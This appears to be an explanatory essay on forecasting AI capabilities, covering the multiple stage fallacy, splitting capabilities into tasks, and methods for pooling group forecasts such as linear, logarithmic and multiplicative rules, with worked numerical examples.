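A forecaster who lists four alternative routes to an AI capability could overestimate its probability, and one who lists four obstacles could underestimate it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, describes the first error. Adding up the routes' probabilities won't always catch it, because the total can correctly exceed 100% when more than one route could succeed.

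Estimates can depend on how the possibilities are listed even when the total is correct. The Stanford physicians knew that their figures had to add up to 100%, yet the average estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at the same level of detail. For Ada, that would mean splitting the ways Y could succeed as finely as the ways it could fail.

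### Multiplying many steps can make a forecast too low

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided the race for the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this forecast as his example in *The multiple stage fallacy*, his name for the error of listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a very small number. For example, six stages at 50% each give 1.6%.

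Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes success at all the earlier stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on the same idea, accepts that a low forecast for Trump may have been reasonable in 2015, but places the error in the later stages. A Trump who had survived four stages would probably have been a much stronger candidate than Silver had in mind, with better than even odds at the last two.

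The best-known example about AI is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they require it to be in use on a large scale by 2043. They list ten steps:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
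| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
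| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Few of these numbers look extreme, but the result is far below the 10% to 45% chance of AGI by 2043 previously given by the judges of the essay contest the authors entered.

One objection is that the steps have common causes. If AI is good enough to pass the first three, it may also speed up work on robots, chips and power plants. The later steps would then be much more likely than they would be without such AI.

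Another objection is that the list leaves out routes where strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI might manage with cruder robots. Multiplying the chances of meeting two separate targets therefore counts some successes as failures. For example, if a charity needs $100 from two donors, and each is equally likely to give $0, $50 or $100, the chance that both give at least $50 is 44%. The chance that they give at least $100 together is 67%, because one large gift is enough.

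Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but say their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AGI. They say they did assume success at the earlier steps, which raised their estimates for chip factories, power plants and cheap chips but lowered some later estimates, since they expect AGI to make regulation and war more likely. They doubt that AI speeding up its own hardware would help much, because chips are approaching physical limits on energy efficiency.

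The reply about conditioning is reasonable, although readers can't easily check whether the adjustments were large enough. The reply about routes is less convincing, because even general steps can compensate for one another. Small errors at each step also compound. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%. A mean of 79% would give a final answer of about 10%, and 93% would give about 50%. Someone who is consistently 20 points too pessimistic might not notice at any single step, but their final answer would be about 25 times too low.

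The list still helps locate disagreements. A reader who is certain the first three steps will happen and accepts the other seven probabilities gets about 10%. Anyone who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is likely must therefore disagree about robots, chips or derailments, or about whether those steps are necessary.

### Splitting questions for AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts by searching the web and giving a probability. Researchers can run them on hundreds of questions, which allows larger tests of decomposition.

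In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Gemini 3 Pro then read that work along with the original research and forecast the main question. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 without the subquestions to 0.132 with them. The forecasts with subquestions also scored better in 94.4% of 10,000 random resamples of the questions, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.

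The improvement may come from the extra research that the subquestions brought, rather than from splitting the question. That research was mostly from two days later, so Gemini had more and newer information. Gemini also read the subforecasts as background and didn't have to compute its answer from them. The experiment supports investigating the parts of a question, but it provides little evidence about multiplying their probabilities.

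*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a more mechanical method. The system starts from a base probability, often from a statistical model, and multiplies the odds by a factor for each relevant piece of news. A base probability of 20% is equivalent to odds of 0.25. News that doubles the odds raises them to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If the system mistakenly counts the same news twice, the odds rise to 1 and the probability to 50%.

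Using GPT-5.4, this method scored 0.1225 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, against 0.1342 for an agent that weighed the evidence in prose (lower is better). On Kalshi, another prediction market, it scored 0.0870 against 0.1028. In a smaller test with 37 events, removing the check for overlapping pieces of news worsened the score from 0.0764 to 0.0824. This is consistent with the warnings about correlated parts, but the test is too small to settle the matter. On stock-price questions, Cao and colleagues found that the system adjusted its forecasts in the right direction 73% of the time and overstated the importance of news much more often than it understated it.

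The adjustments in this system are for evidence about an event, while component tasks must happen before the event. Still, both methods require a forecaster to say how the parts are related, and both go wrong when the forecaster treats overlapping parts as separate.

A third study suggests that choosing the parts is difficult too. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) ran AI forecasters many times on the same questions and looked for cruxes, the subquestions on which the forecasts disagreed and which could have changed their conclusions. They also asked models to predict the cruxes in advance. On whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model predicted that the crux would be whether the airline kept enough cash, but one subquestion on which the forecasts differed was the airline's score on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk.

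Across 59 basketball games and 15 questions from Metaculus, the predicted cruxes matched the actual ones less often than if Reber and colleagues had shuffled all the cruxes randomly between the two lists. The predicted cruxes were therefore a poor guide to the actual ones, although for the basketball games the models had read all the reports that the forecasts relied on. The result doesn't mean that a model would do better by naming topics at random, because shuffled lists come from the same pool and so overlap a lot. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many, and Reber and colleagues recommend comparing many forecasts.

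People may be better at this than the models were. But if the result also holds for people, a group shouldn't rely on a list of tasks that one person wrote in advance. Asking several forecasters for their reasons and comparing the answers is more likely to find the tasks they disagree on.

### How far to trust task forecasts

None of these experiments tested forecasts of AI capabilities years ahead, and they don't justify routinely replacing an overall forecast with one computed from task forecasts. A forecast for a single task deserves more trust than an overall forecast when the task has its own evidence, such as a trend in test scores or a series of robot demonstrations. The computed forecast for the capability needs more caution because it also depends on the list of tasks being complete and the links between them being right. A forecaster can think through the links between two or three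 tasks, but with ten, a small bias shared across the task forecasts can dominate the result.

A sensible procedure is for Ada to give an overall forecast, forecast the tasks, and then reconsider. Suppose her overall forecast is 35% and her task forecasts imply 20%. She may have left out a route to the capability, underestimated how closely the tasks are linked, or not thought hard about her first answer. If she can't find the cause of the difference, a figure between the two is reasonable.

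In the original example, this procedure changes nothing, because each forecaster's task probabilities multiply to the 18% they report. The useful information is why they disagree about X, which Ada puts at 90% and Ben at 20%. Ben's overall forecast rises to 81% if Ada's evidence persuades him to accept 90% for X, and Ada's falls to 4% if Ben's doubts persuade her to accept 20%.

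## Should a group average the task forecasts or the overall forecasts?

Suppose Ada and Ben have explained their reasons to each other and neither has changed their forecasts. Their group still needs one forecast. It can pool by task, which means combining their forecasts for X, combining their forecasts for Y, and computing a forecast for the capability from the results. Or it can pool overall forecasts, which means combining the capability forecasts that Ada and Ben each compute. They already agree about the capability, so averaging their overall forecasts changes nothing, but averaging their task forecasts can move the shared forecast by years.

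### Averaging the dates

Ada expects X in 2028 and Ben expects it in 2035, so their average date for X is mid-2031. Their average for Y is also mid-2031. The effect on the capability depends on how the tasks combine:

| Structure | Ada | Ben | Averaging by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability needs both tasks | 2035 | 2035 | mid-2031 |
| Either task is enough | 2028 | 2028 | mid-2031 |
| The tasks come in sequence | 2037 | 2037 | 2037 |

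If the capability needs both tasks, averaging the forecasts for each task gives a date three and a half years earlier than the one Ada and Ben agree on. If either task is enough, it gives a date three and a half years later. If the tasks happen in sequence, each task averages five and a half years, and the total is still 11 years.

The first row is an instance of a general inequality:

latest of the average dates ≤ average of the latest dates

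No forecaster's date for X is later than that forecaster's own latest date, so the average date for X can't be later than the average of the latest dates. The same is true of Y. The later of the two average dates equals the average of the latest dates only if every forecaster puts the same task last (alone or tied). For earliest dates the inequality is reversed, and for sums the order of averaging and adding makes no difference.

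The gap can be larger with more forecasters and tasks. Suppose a capability needs ten tasks, and each of ten forecasters expects nine of them in 2028 and one in 2035, with a different late task for each forecaster. Every forecaster then expects the capability in 2035, but the average date for every task is late 2028.

### Averaging the probabilities

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of probabilities. With equal weights, Ada's 90% and Ben's 20% for X by the end of 2030 average 55%, and so do their forecasts for Y. If the group treats the tasks as independent, as Ada and Ben do, pooling the task forecasts gives an overall forecast of 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30%. Pooling the overall forecasts instead gives (18% + 18%) ÷ 2 = 18%.

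Pooling by task gives the higher figure here because Ada is more confident about one task and Ben is more confident about the other. Suppose instead that Ada gave both tasks 90% and Ben gave both 20%. Their overall forecasts would be 81% and 4%, which average about 43%. The average for each task would still be 55%, so pooling by task would still give 30%, now the lower figure.

*Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions* (Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen, 2018) compares averaging people's inputs before running a model with averaging the results afterward. Its example is a model of how people find their way around airports, which links 49 factors and uses probabilities from 99 survey respondents. Averaging the respondents' probabilities and running the model once gave an 81% chance that a traveler would find the way effectively. Running the model separately for each respondent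 and averaging the results gave 75%. For the chance of good visual communication in the terminal, averaging the inputs gave the lower figure, 71% compared with 82%.

Nobody knows the true figures, so the comparison can't show which order is more accurate. A single model with averaged inputs is quicker to update and to use for what-if questions. Keeping 99 models takes more work, but it preserves the spread of opinion and the links between factors that each respondent had in mind.

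### Logarithmic pooling

Logarithmic pooling takes a geometric mean of the probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. To pool Ada's and Ben's full views, the group starts with the four possible outcomes for the end of 2030:

| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Linear pool | Geometric mean | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
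| Both X and Y | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 36% |
| X only | 72% | 2% | 37% | 12% | 24% |
| Y only | 2% | 72% | 37% | 12% | 24% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 16% |

The geometric means add up to only 50%, so rescaling them to 100% doubles each one. The chance of both tasks becomes 36%, although Ada and Ben each gave it 18%.

Pooling by task gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds. Ada's odds for X are 9 and Ben's are 0.25, so the pooled odds are √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, a probability of 60%. The pooled probability of Y is also 60%, so the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

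But if the group asks only whether the capability will arrive, both forecasters answer 18% yes and 82% no. The geometric means are also 18% and 82%, which need no rescaling, so the pooled forecast is 18%. Logarithmic pooling therefore gives 36% if the group separates the three ways of failing before it pools, and 18% if it doesn't.

The 36% comes from the very low probabilities in the table. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that logarithmic pooling gives more weight to low probabilities than linear pooling does.

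Ben gives "X only" a 2% chance and Ada gives "Y only" a 2% chance, so pooling their forecasts sharply lowers the probabilities of those two outcomes and raises the other two.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives a simpler example of the same effect. Forecasts of 1% and 10% have a linear pool of 5.5% and a logarithmic pool of about 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only to 5.05%, while the logarithmic pool falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity helps if the extreme forecaster has strong evidence and hurts if they are overconfident. A single forecast of 0% forces the logarithmic pool to 0%, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the veto effect.

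A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, objects to averaging log odds separately for each question. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives each event about 32.5%, so the three add up to only about 97%. If the group rescales them to total 100%, the forecast for A depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C. A commenter replied that medians and averaged log odds have consistently beaten averaged probabilities on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. That is a good reason to use them for a single question, but it doesn't show whether a group should pool its forecasts for the tasks or for the overall capability.

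### Three properties that conflict

The rules give different answers because each preserves something different. A group might want all of these:

- Agreement: if everyone gives an event the same probability, the group does too.
- Independence: if everyone thinks two tasks are independent, the group does too.
- Consistency with new evidence: the result is the same whether the forecasters update on news and then pool, or pool and then update.

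| Rule | Agreement | Independence | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling of the four outcomes | Yes (18%) | No | No |
| Logarithmic pooling of the four outcomes | No (36%) | Yes | Yes |
| Linear pooling by task | No (30%) | Yes | Only for some news |

If the group linearly pools the forecasts for the four outcomes, the two tasks are no longer independent. In the linear pool, X has a 55% chance of success and there is an 18% chance that both tasks succeed, so the chance of Y if X succeeds is 18 ÷ 55 = 33%. If X fails, the chance of Y is 37 ÷ 45 = 82%. The group would then believe that success at X makes Y less likely, although neither Ada nor Ben thinks so. The group's belief is partly reasonable, because success at X would suggest that Ada is the better forecaster, and she doubts Y.

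New evidence causes a problem for linear pooling, because the result depends on whether the group pools or updates first. Using the same numbers, suppose the group learns that AI has achieved X. If it pools first and then updates, it gives Y a 33% chance. If Ada and Ben update first, Ada still gives Y 20% and Ben still gives it 90%, so the average is 55%. Logarithmic pooling gives 60% in either order.

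*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) shows how this inconsistency can cost a group money. In its example, a company's board has two equal camps. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses the figures. Both camps consider the factories independent, so both give a 5/9 chance that exactly one will succeed.

The board bets according to its average forecasts. It pays $20,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds, which looks worth about $20,600. The anvil factory then fails, so the bet will pay only if balloons succeed. The camps' average forecast for balloons is 1/2, so the board pays $18,000 for a second bet that returns $37,000 if balloons fail. It has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens. If anvils had succeeded, a second bet at the same price on balloons succeeding would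 have caused the same loss.

The board loses because it takes a new average of its members' forecasts after the news. If it had updated its original pooled forecast instead, it would have given balloons a 5/9 chance and found the second bet too expensive. Logarithmic pooling also avoids the loss. It gives each of the four outcomes 25%, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 50%, and the board declines the first bet even though every member favors it.

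Russell and colleagues also prove that no rule can treat two forecasters equally, keep every probability they agree on, and be consistent with new evidence. For larger groups, they prove a similar result for rules that also ignore which outcome is which. That version has a short proof. Suppose two forecasters divide their probability among three tasks that could be the bottleneck:

| Possible bottleneck | X | Y | Z |
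|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Second forecaster | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Group | 5/14 | 5/14 | 2/7 |

The group must give Z a 2/7 chance of being the bottleneck, because both forecasters do, and must split the rest equally between X and Y, because the forecasters' probabilities for those two are swapped. Suppose AI then achieves X early, which rules it out as the bottleneck. The first forecaster now gives Y 2/3 and Z 1/3, and the second gives Y 1/3 and Z 2/3. These probabilities are also swapped, so the group should now give Y and Z 1/2 each. But updating the group's earlier probabilities gives Y 5/9 and Z 4/9.

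Logarithmic pooling doesn't always preserve independence either. It does if every forecaster treats all the tasks as independent, however many there are. But Russell and colleagues note that with more than four possible outcomes, pooling can make two events dependent even though every forecaster considers them independent. This could happen, for instance, if forecasters consider X and Y independent but think a third task depends on both.

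### The discursive dilemma

Courts face a similar choice. In the discursive dilemma, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986, majority votes on the premises imply one verdict and a majority vote on the verdict gives the other. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) describes a version in which the judges are unanimous about the verdict. A defendant owes damages only if there was a duty of care, the defendant was negligent, and the negligence caused the harm.

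| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every premise has a two-to-one majority, so the premises imply that the defendant must pay, but all three judges think the defendant should not.

The same thing can happen with median dates. Suppose a capability needs three tasks, and three forecasters each expect two of the tasks in 2028 and the other in 2035, but each picks a different task as the late one. All three expect the capability in 2035. The median date for every task is 2028, however, so pooling the task forecasts gives 2028 for the capability.

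Nehring also gives an example with probabilities that is almost identical to Ada and Ben's. Two investors consider a project that would return ten times its cost if two independent events both happen. One gives the first event 90% and the second 10%, and the other gives the reverse. Each puts the chance of success at 9%, so each would refuse to invest. Pooling by event gives 50% for each event and 25% for both, so the group invests.

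A different rule removes the conflict for some structures. When both tasks are needed, Ada and Ben could take the geometric mean of their probabilities for each task, without rescaling. That gives √(0.9 × 0.2) = 42% for each task and 18% for both, which matches the overall forecast they agreed on. But if either task were enough, the same rule would give 67% instead of the 92% they both gave.

With more complicated structures, the conflict can't be avoided this way. Nehring considers a capability with three possible routes, each of which needs two tasks of its own. Suppose that for each of the six tasks, one of three forecasters says 90% and the other two say 10%. If each forecaster's two 90% forecasts fall on the same route, all three put the capability at about 81%. If they fall on different routes, all three put it at about 18%. A rule that pools each task separately and treats the forecasters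 equally receives the same six sets of numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. That answer must differ from the forecasters' shared overall forecast in at least one case.

Nehring argues that a group should be reluctant to overrule a unanimous view if its members are deciding for their own benefit, but that unanimity matters less if they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. A forecasting group mainly wants to be accurate, so neither argument settles which forecasts it should average.

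In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) defend pooling the premises first. They argue that people usually form a view of a combined event from their views of its parts, and that agreement about the combined event can be "spurious" if people disagree about the parts. On this view, the group need not preserve Ada and Ben's shared 18%.

Agreement about a single task can be spurious too. Suppose Ada and Ben both gave task X 25%, but X had two stages. Ada gave the stages 100% and 25%, while Ben gave them 25% and 100%. Averaging their forecasts for each stage would raise the forecast for X to 0.625 × 0.625 = 39%. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no formal test identifies the basic events. A group that averages task forecasts therefore has to choose how finely to divide the tasks, and its choice can change the overall forecast.

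### Who could be right about which task

Each order of pooling makes an assumption about who is right. Here, being right about a task means giving the probability that all the available evidence supports. Linear pooling of overall forecasts amounts to choosing Ada or Ben at random and using that person's forecasts for both tasks. Linear pooling by task amounts to choosing at random separately for each task, which allows four combinations:

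| Right about X | Right about Y | Chance of both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (90%) | Ben (90%) | 81% |
| Ada (90%) | Ada (20%) | 18% |
| Ben (20%) | Ben (90%) | 18% |
| Ben (20%) | Ada (20%) | 4% |

The four rows average 30%, the same as pooling by task. Pooling the overall forecasts uses only the two middle rows, so the 18% Ada and Ben agree on depends on each of them being right about both tasks or wrong about both.

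The group doesn't have to choose between these extremes. Let s be the chance that the same person is right about both tasks, and suppose Ada and Ben are equally likely to be right about each. The middle rows both give 18%, and the outer rows average 42.5%, so:

shared forecast = s × 18% + (1 − s) × 42.5%

If s is 100%, the forecast is 18%, and if s is 50%, it is 30%. An s of 80% gives about 23%.

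This reasoning holds only if one of the two forecasters is right about each task. Other rules may do better if the truth could lie between their forecasts, or if each has evidence the other lacks. One such rule is extremizing, which can move a pooled probability beyond both forecasts.

### Averaging dates is different from averaging probabilities

The four combinations also apply to dates. If Ada is right about X and Ben about Y, both tasks arrive in 2028 and so does the capability. In the other three combinations, at least one task arrives in 2035. Pooling by task with probabilities therefore gives a 25% chance of 2028 and a 75% chance of 2035. The median is still 2035, and the average is early 2033. Averaging the two dates for each task instead gives mid-2031, which is not the date in any of the four combinations.

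Mid-2031 makes sense if Ada's and Ben's dates are instead noisy estimates of the same true dates, for example because both are extrapolating the same trend with random errors. The truth would then probably lie between their estimates. Averaging by task first would also reduce the bias noted earlier, that the latest of several noisy estimates tends to be too late. But Ada and Ben disagree by seven years in opposite directions on two tasks, which looks more like a difference in beliefs than random error.

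A group can combine full forecasts by averaging the probabilities at each date or the dates at each probability. Averaging probabilities, also called linear pooling, keeps both views visible. In a medical statistics example, *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* shows that the linear pool of two experts' curves had two peaks and a 95% range of 0.40 to 2.79. The logarithmic pool peaked where the curves crossed and had a narrower range, 0.77 to 2.22.

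Averaging dates also works badly when some forecasters give extremely late ones. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which some respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Logarithmic pooling failed on the same survey because, at almost any date, many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%, which forces the pooled probability to one extreme or the other.

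Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes it across probabilities or across dates, though with very low confidence that it was an improvement. The median works well for a single question, but taking it for each task separately can still produce a date seven years before the one everybody gave, as in the three-forecaster example.

### Reconciling forecasts that don't fit together

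People often forecast only the parts they know about. Suppose Ada forecasts only X, at 90%; Ben only Y, at 90%; and a colleague only the capability, at 18%. These forecasts can't all be right, because if X and Y each have a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that both succeed is at least 80%.

*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes a method for such cases called the coherent approximation principle, which Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed. It finds the mutually consistent probabilities that require the smallest total squared change to the original forecasts. Here it moves each forecast by about 21 points, to 69% for X, 69% for Y and 39% for the capability. In Osherson and Vardi's experiments, reconciling a panel's forecasts this way made them more accurate. Finding the best solution is slow for large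 panels, so Predd and colleagues repeatedly reconcile small groups of related forecasts, one group at a time.

When Ada and Ben both forecast everything, this method gives the same answer as linear pooling: 55% for X, 55% for Y and 18% for the capability. Those figures are consistent, because if two tasks each have a 55% chance of success, the chance that both succeed can be anywhere from 10% to 55%. It would be about 30% if the tasks were independent, but the method doesn't require independence. Reconciliation therefore doesn't determine whether the group should use 18% or 30%.

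Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, objects that the method's result can change when someone fills in a blank that their other forecasts already determine. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen. One person gives them probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. Another gives the first two 20% and 60% and leaves the third blank, but it must be 20% because the probabilities add up to 100%. The method gives the third outcome 42.5% if the blank stays and 35% if the person fills it in.

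For groups that want to state a single shared view, such as a paper's coauthors, Pettigrew proposes filling in each person's missing forecasts in the least opinionated way and then pooling as usual. In the example with the colleague, Ada's missing forecast for Y and Ben's for X both become 50%. The colleague's remaining 82% is split evenly among the three outcomes in which at least one task fails. A linear pool then gives each task 62% and the capability 36%. It also gives a 12% chance that both tasks fail. The coherent approximation principle gives that outcome no chance, although nobody had ruled it out.

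The 50% is the weakness, because a forecaster who says nothing about a robot task probably doesn't mean that it has an even chance by 2030. Asking Ada about Y would be better than filling in an answer for her.

### Evidence that accuracy is specific to tasks

The choice between 18% and 30% depends on s, the chance that the same person is right about both tasks. A group can learn something about s by comparing each member's past accuracy on questions like X with their accuracy on questions like Y. If the same people did well on both, s is high. If some did well on robotics and others on coding, s is lower, and the group should give each person more weight on the kind of task they have forecast well.

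The shared forecast should also depend on the reasons behind the task forecasts. Suppose a single theory explains both Ada's 90% for X and her 20% for Y, for example that AI quickly masters tasks with plenty of training data and struggles with the rest. She is then probably right about both tasks or wrong about both. If Ben's forecasts come from a single rival theory, the shared forecast should stay near 18%.

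If Ada works on X and Ben works on Y, each may have good evidence about their own task and only an impression of the other. Using each person's forecast for the task they know gives 90% × 90% = 81%. If Ada worked on Y and Ben on X, the same method would give 20% × 20% = 4%. Nehring shows that whenever separate experts decide separate premises, they can overrule a view that everyone shares. Overruling the shared view may be right if the group has real specialists.

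*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Peng, Luo and colleagues tested 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, a weighted linear pool of two weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one, so forecasters with worse overall scores can still contribute. The gains also varied by question category, as one would expect if accuracy were partly subject-specific, though the categories may differ in other ways.

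The question set Peng and colleagues used includes questions about whether two events will both happen. Researchers could use these to compare the two orders directly, pooling forecasts for each event in one test and for the pair in the other. The results would be most relevant to AI capabilities if the events were as closely connected as AI tasks are.

Until a group has this kind of evidence, it can reasonably assume that s is between 50% and 100%, because general skill and broad theories of AI progress affect all of a person's forecasts. For Ada and Ben, that puts the shared forecast between 18% and 30%.

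## Is agreement reached for different reasons stronger evidence?

Two people with separate evidence know more together than either does alone, so their agreement can justify a shared forecast more extreme than either of their own. For Ada and Ben, separate evidence could put the best shared forecast outside the earlier range of 18% to 30%. But agreement can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because their reasons may contradict each other or both people may have copied the same public date.

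### Separate evidence adds up

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) give an example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Each should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is the two-headed one, because that coin is twice as likely to land heads.

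If both forecasters saw the same flip, the shared forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 4/5, because the two-headed coin is four times as likely as a fair coin to land heads twice. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so nobody can choose between 2/3 and 4/5 without knowing whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

Moving a pooled forecast further from its starting point in this way is called extremizing. Satopää and colleagues work out how far to move it using a partial information model. In the model, all the evidence about a question is a pool of tiny pieces, some positive and some negative, and the event happens if they add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the probability of the event given that sum. Forecasters' pieces may overlap completely, partly or not at all.

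Suppose the starting point is 50%, two forecasters each see 30% of the pool, and both then say 70%. The model gives these shared forecasts:

| Share of each forecaster's evidence that the other also has | Shared forecast |
|---|---|
| All | 70% |
| Half | 77% |
| None | 92% |

In the model, a group should usually extremize more when it has more forecasters or each knows more, and less when their evidence overlaps. Satopää and colleagues suggest averaging forecasts from people who work closely together and using stronger methods for people who study separate sources. Most AI forecasters read the same papers and follow the same test results, so they are probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

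Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why sensible people give forecasts that are too cautious for a group. Someone whose evidence points strongly to "yes" may still say only 60%, because she knows there is evidence she hasn't seen. That caution is right for her, but the group has seen more of the evidence than she has. To correct for this, Baron and colleagues use a formula in which p is the pooled probability:

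extremized probability = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 1, the forecast stays the same. If a is 2.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%. Baron and colleagues found that values above 1 improved forecasts of international events, but they later found cases where values below 1 worked better, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. A group therefore needs a track record to choose a, and nobody has a long track record of forecasting AI decades ahead.

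### What "more extreme" means for a date

If a group applied the formula to its forecast for every year, probabilities below 50% would fall and those above 50% would rise. With a = 2, a 25% chance by 2031 would become 10%, and a 75% chance by 2042 would become 90%. The group would be claiming to know the date more precisely, but its median date would not change.

For a date, "more extreme" should mean further from the forecast the group would have made before its members gathered separate evidence. For the probability of arrival by a given year, the calculation is:

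shared odds = Ada's odds × Ben's odds ÷ starting odds

Suppose Ada and Ben each give a 50% chance by the end of 2035, or odds of 1. If both started from 30%, or odds of 3/7, the shared odds are 7/3, a probability of 70%. Both found evidence for an earlier arrival, so the shared median should be earlier than 2035. If both started from 70%, the same calculation gives 30%, and the shared median should be later than 2035.

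A group can combine two whole forecasts by multiplying the two forecasters' probabilities for each date, dividing by the starting probability for that date, and rescaling so the results total 100%. Suppose the starting forecast is a bell curve centered on 2045 with a standard deviation of eight years. After separate research, Ada and Ben each arrive at a bell curve centered on 2035 with a standard deviation of four years. The shared curve is centered about a year and a half before 2035, with a standard deviation of three years.

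### The multiplicative rule

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes a similar rule, called Upco, for people who learn each other's probabilities but not the evidence behind them. For a yes-or-no question, each person multiplies their own odds by the other person's.

Easwaran and colleagues use an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague's answer supports it. Multiplying their odds, roughly 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, raises it to about 99.9%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy.

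The rule suits people who are equally reliable and have separate evidence. It also assumes that the chance of someone reporting a probability p is proportional to p if the event is going to happen, and to 1 − p if it isn't. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut for when a full calculation is impractical. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) cites further support from Franz Dietrich, who showed that for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

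Ada and Ben both give the capability an 18% chance by the end of 2030, which is odds of about 0.22. Multiplying 0.22 by 0.22 gives odds of about 0.05, a probability of about 5%. But the rule can also work with several possible outcomes. In that case, each person multiplies the two probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Product | Rescaled |
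|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both X and Y | 18% | 18% | 3.24% | 48% |
| X only | 72% | 2% | 1.44% | 21% |
| Y only | 2% | 72% | 1.44% | 21% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% | 0.64% | 9% |

The same rule, applied to the same two people, gives 5% or 48% depending on how the group asks the question.

The rule treats 50% as neutral on the yes-or-no question, so each 18% forecast counts as evidence against the capability, and two count twice as much as one. The calculation does not account for Ada doubting one task and Ben doubting the other.

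With four outcomes, the rule combines Ada's doubt about Y with Ben's confidence in it, and does the same for X, where their views are reversed. Multiplying their odds for X, 9 and 0.25, gives 2.25, or a probability of 69%. The result for Y is also 69%, so the probability of both is 69% of 69%, or 48%. Each task ends up above 50% because 90% is further from 50% than 20% is. If the two figures had been 80% and 10%, the rule would have given 31% for each task and 9.5% for both, only slightly above the 8% Ada and Ben would each have given.

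The same explanation applies to a three-outcome example from Easwaran and colleagues. Two people each give the middle outcome a 1/3 chance. If both also give the first outcome 1/2 and the last 1/6, the rule lowers the middle outcome to 29%. If one of them swaps the first and last figures, the rule raises it to 40%, because each person now gives only 1/6 to the outcome the other thinks most likely.

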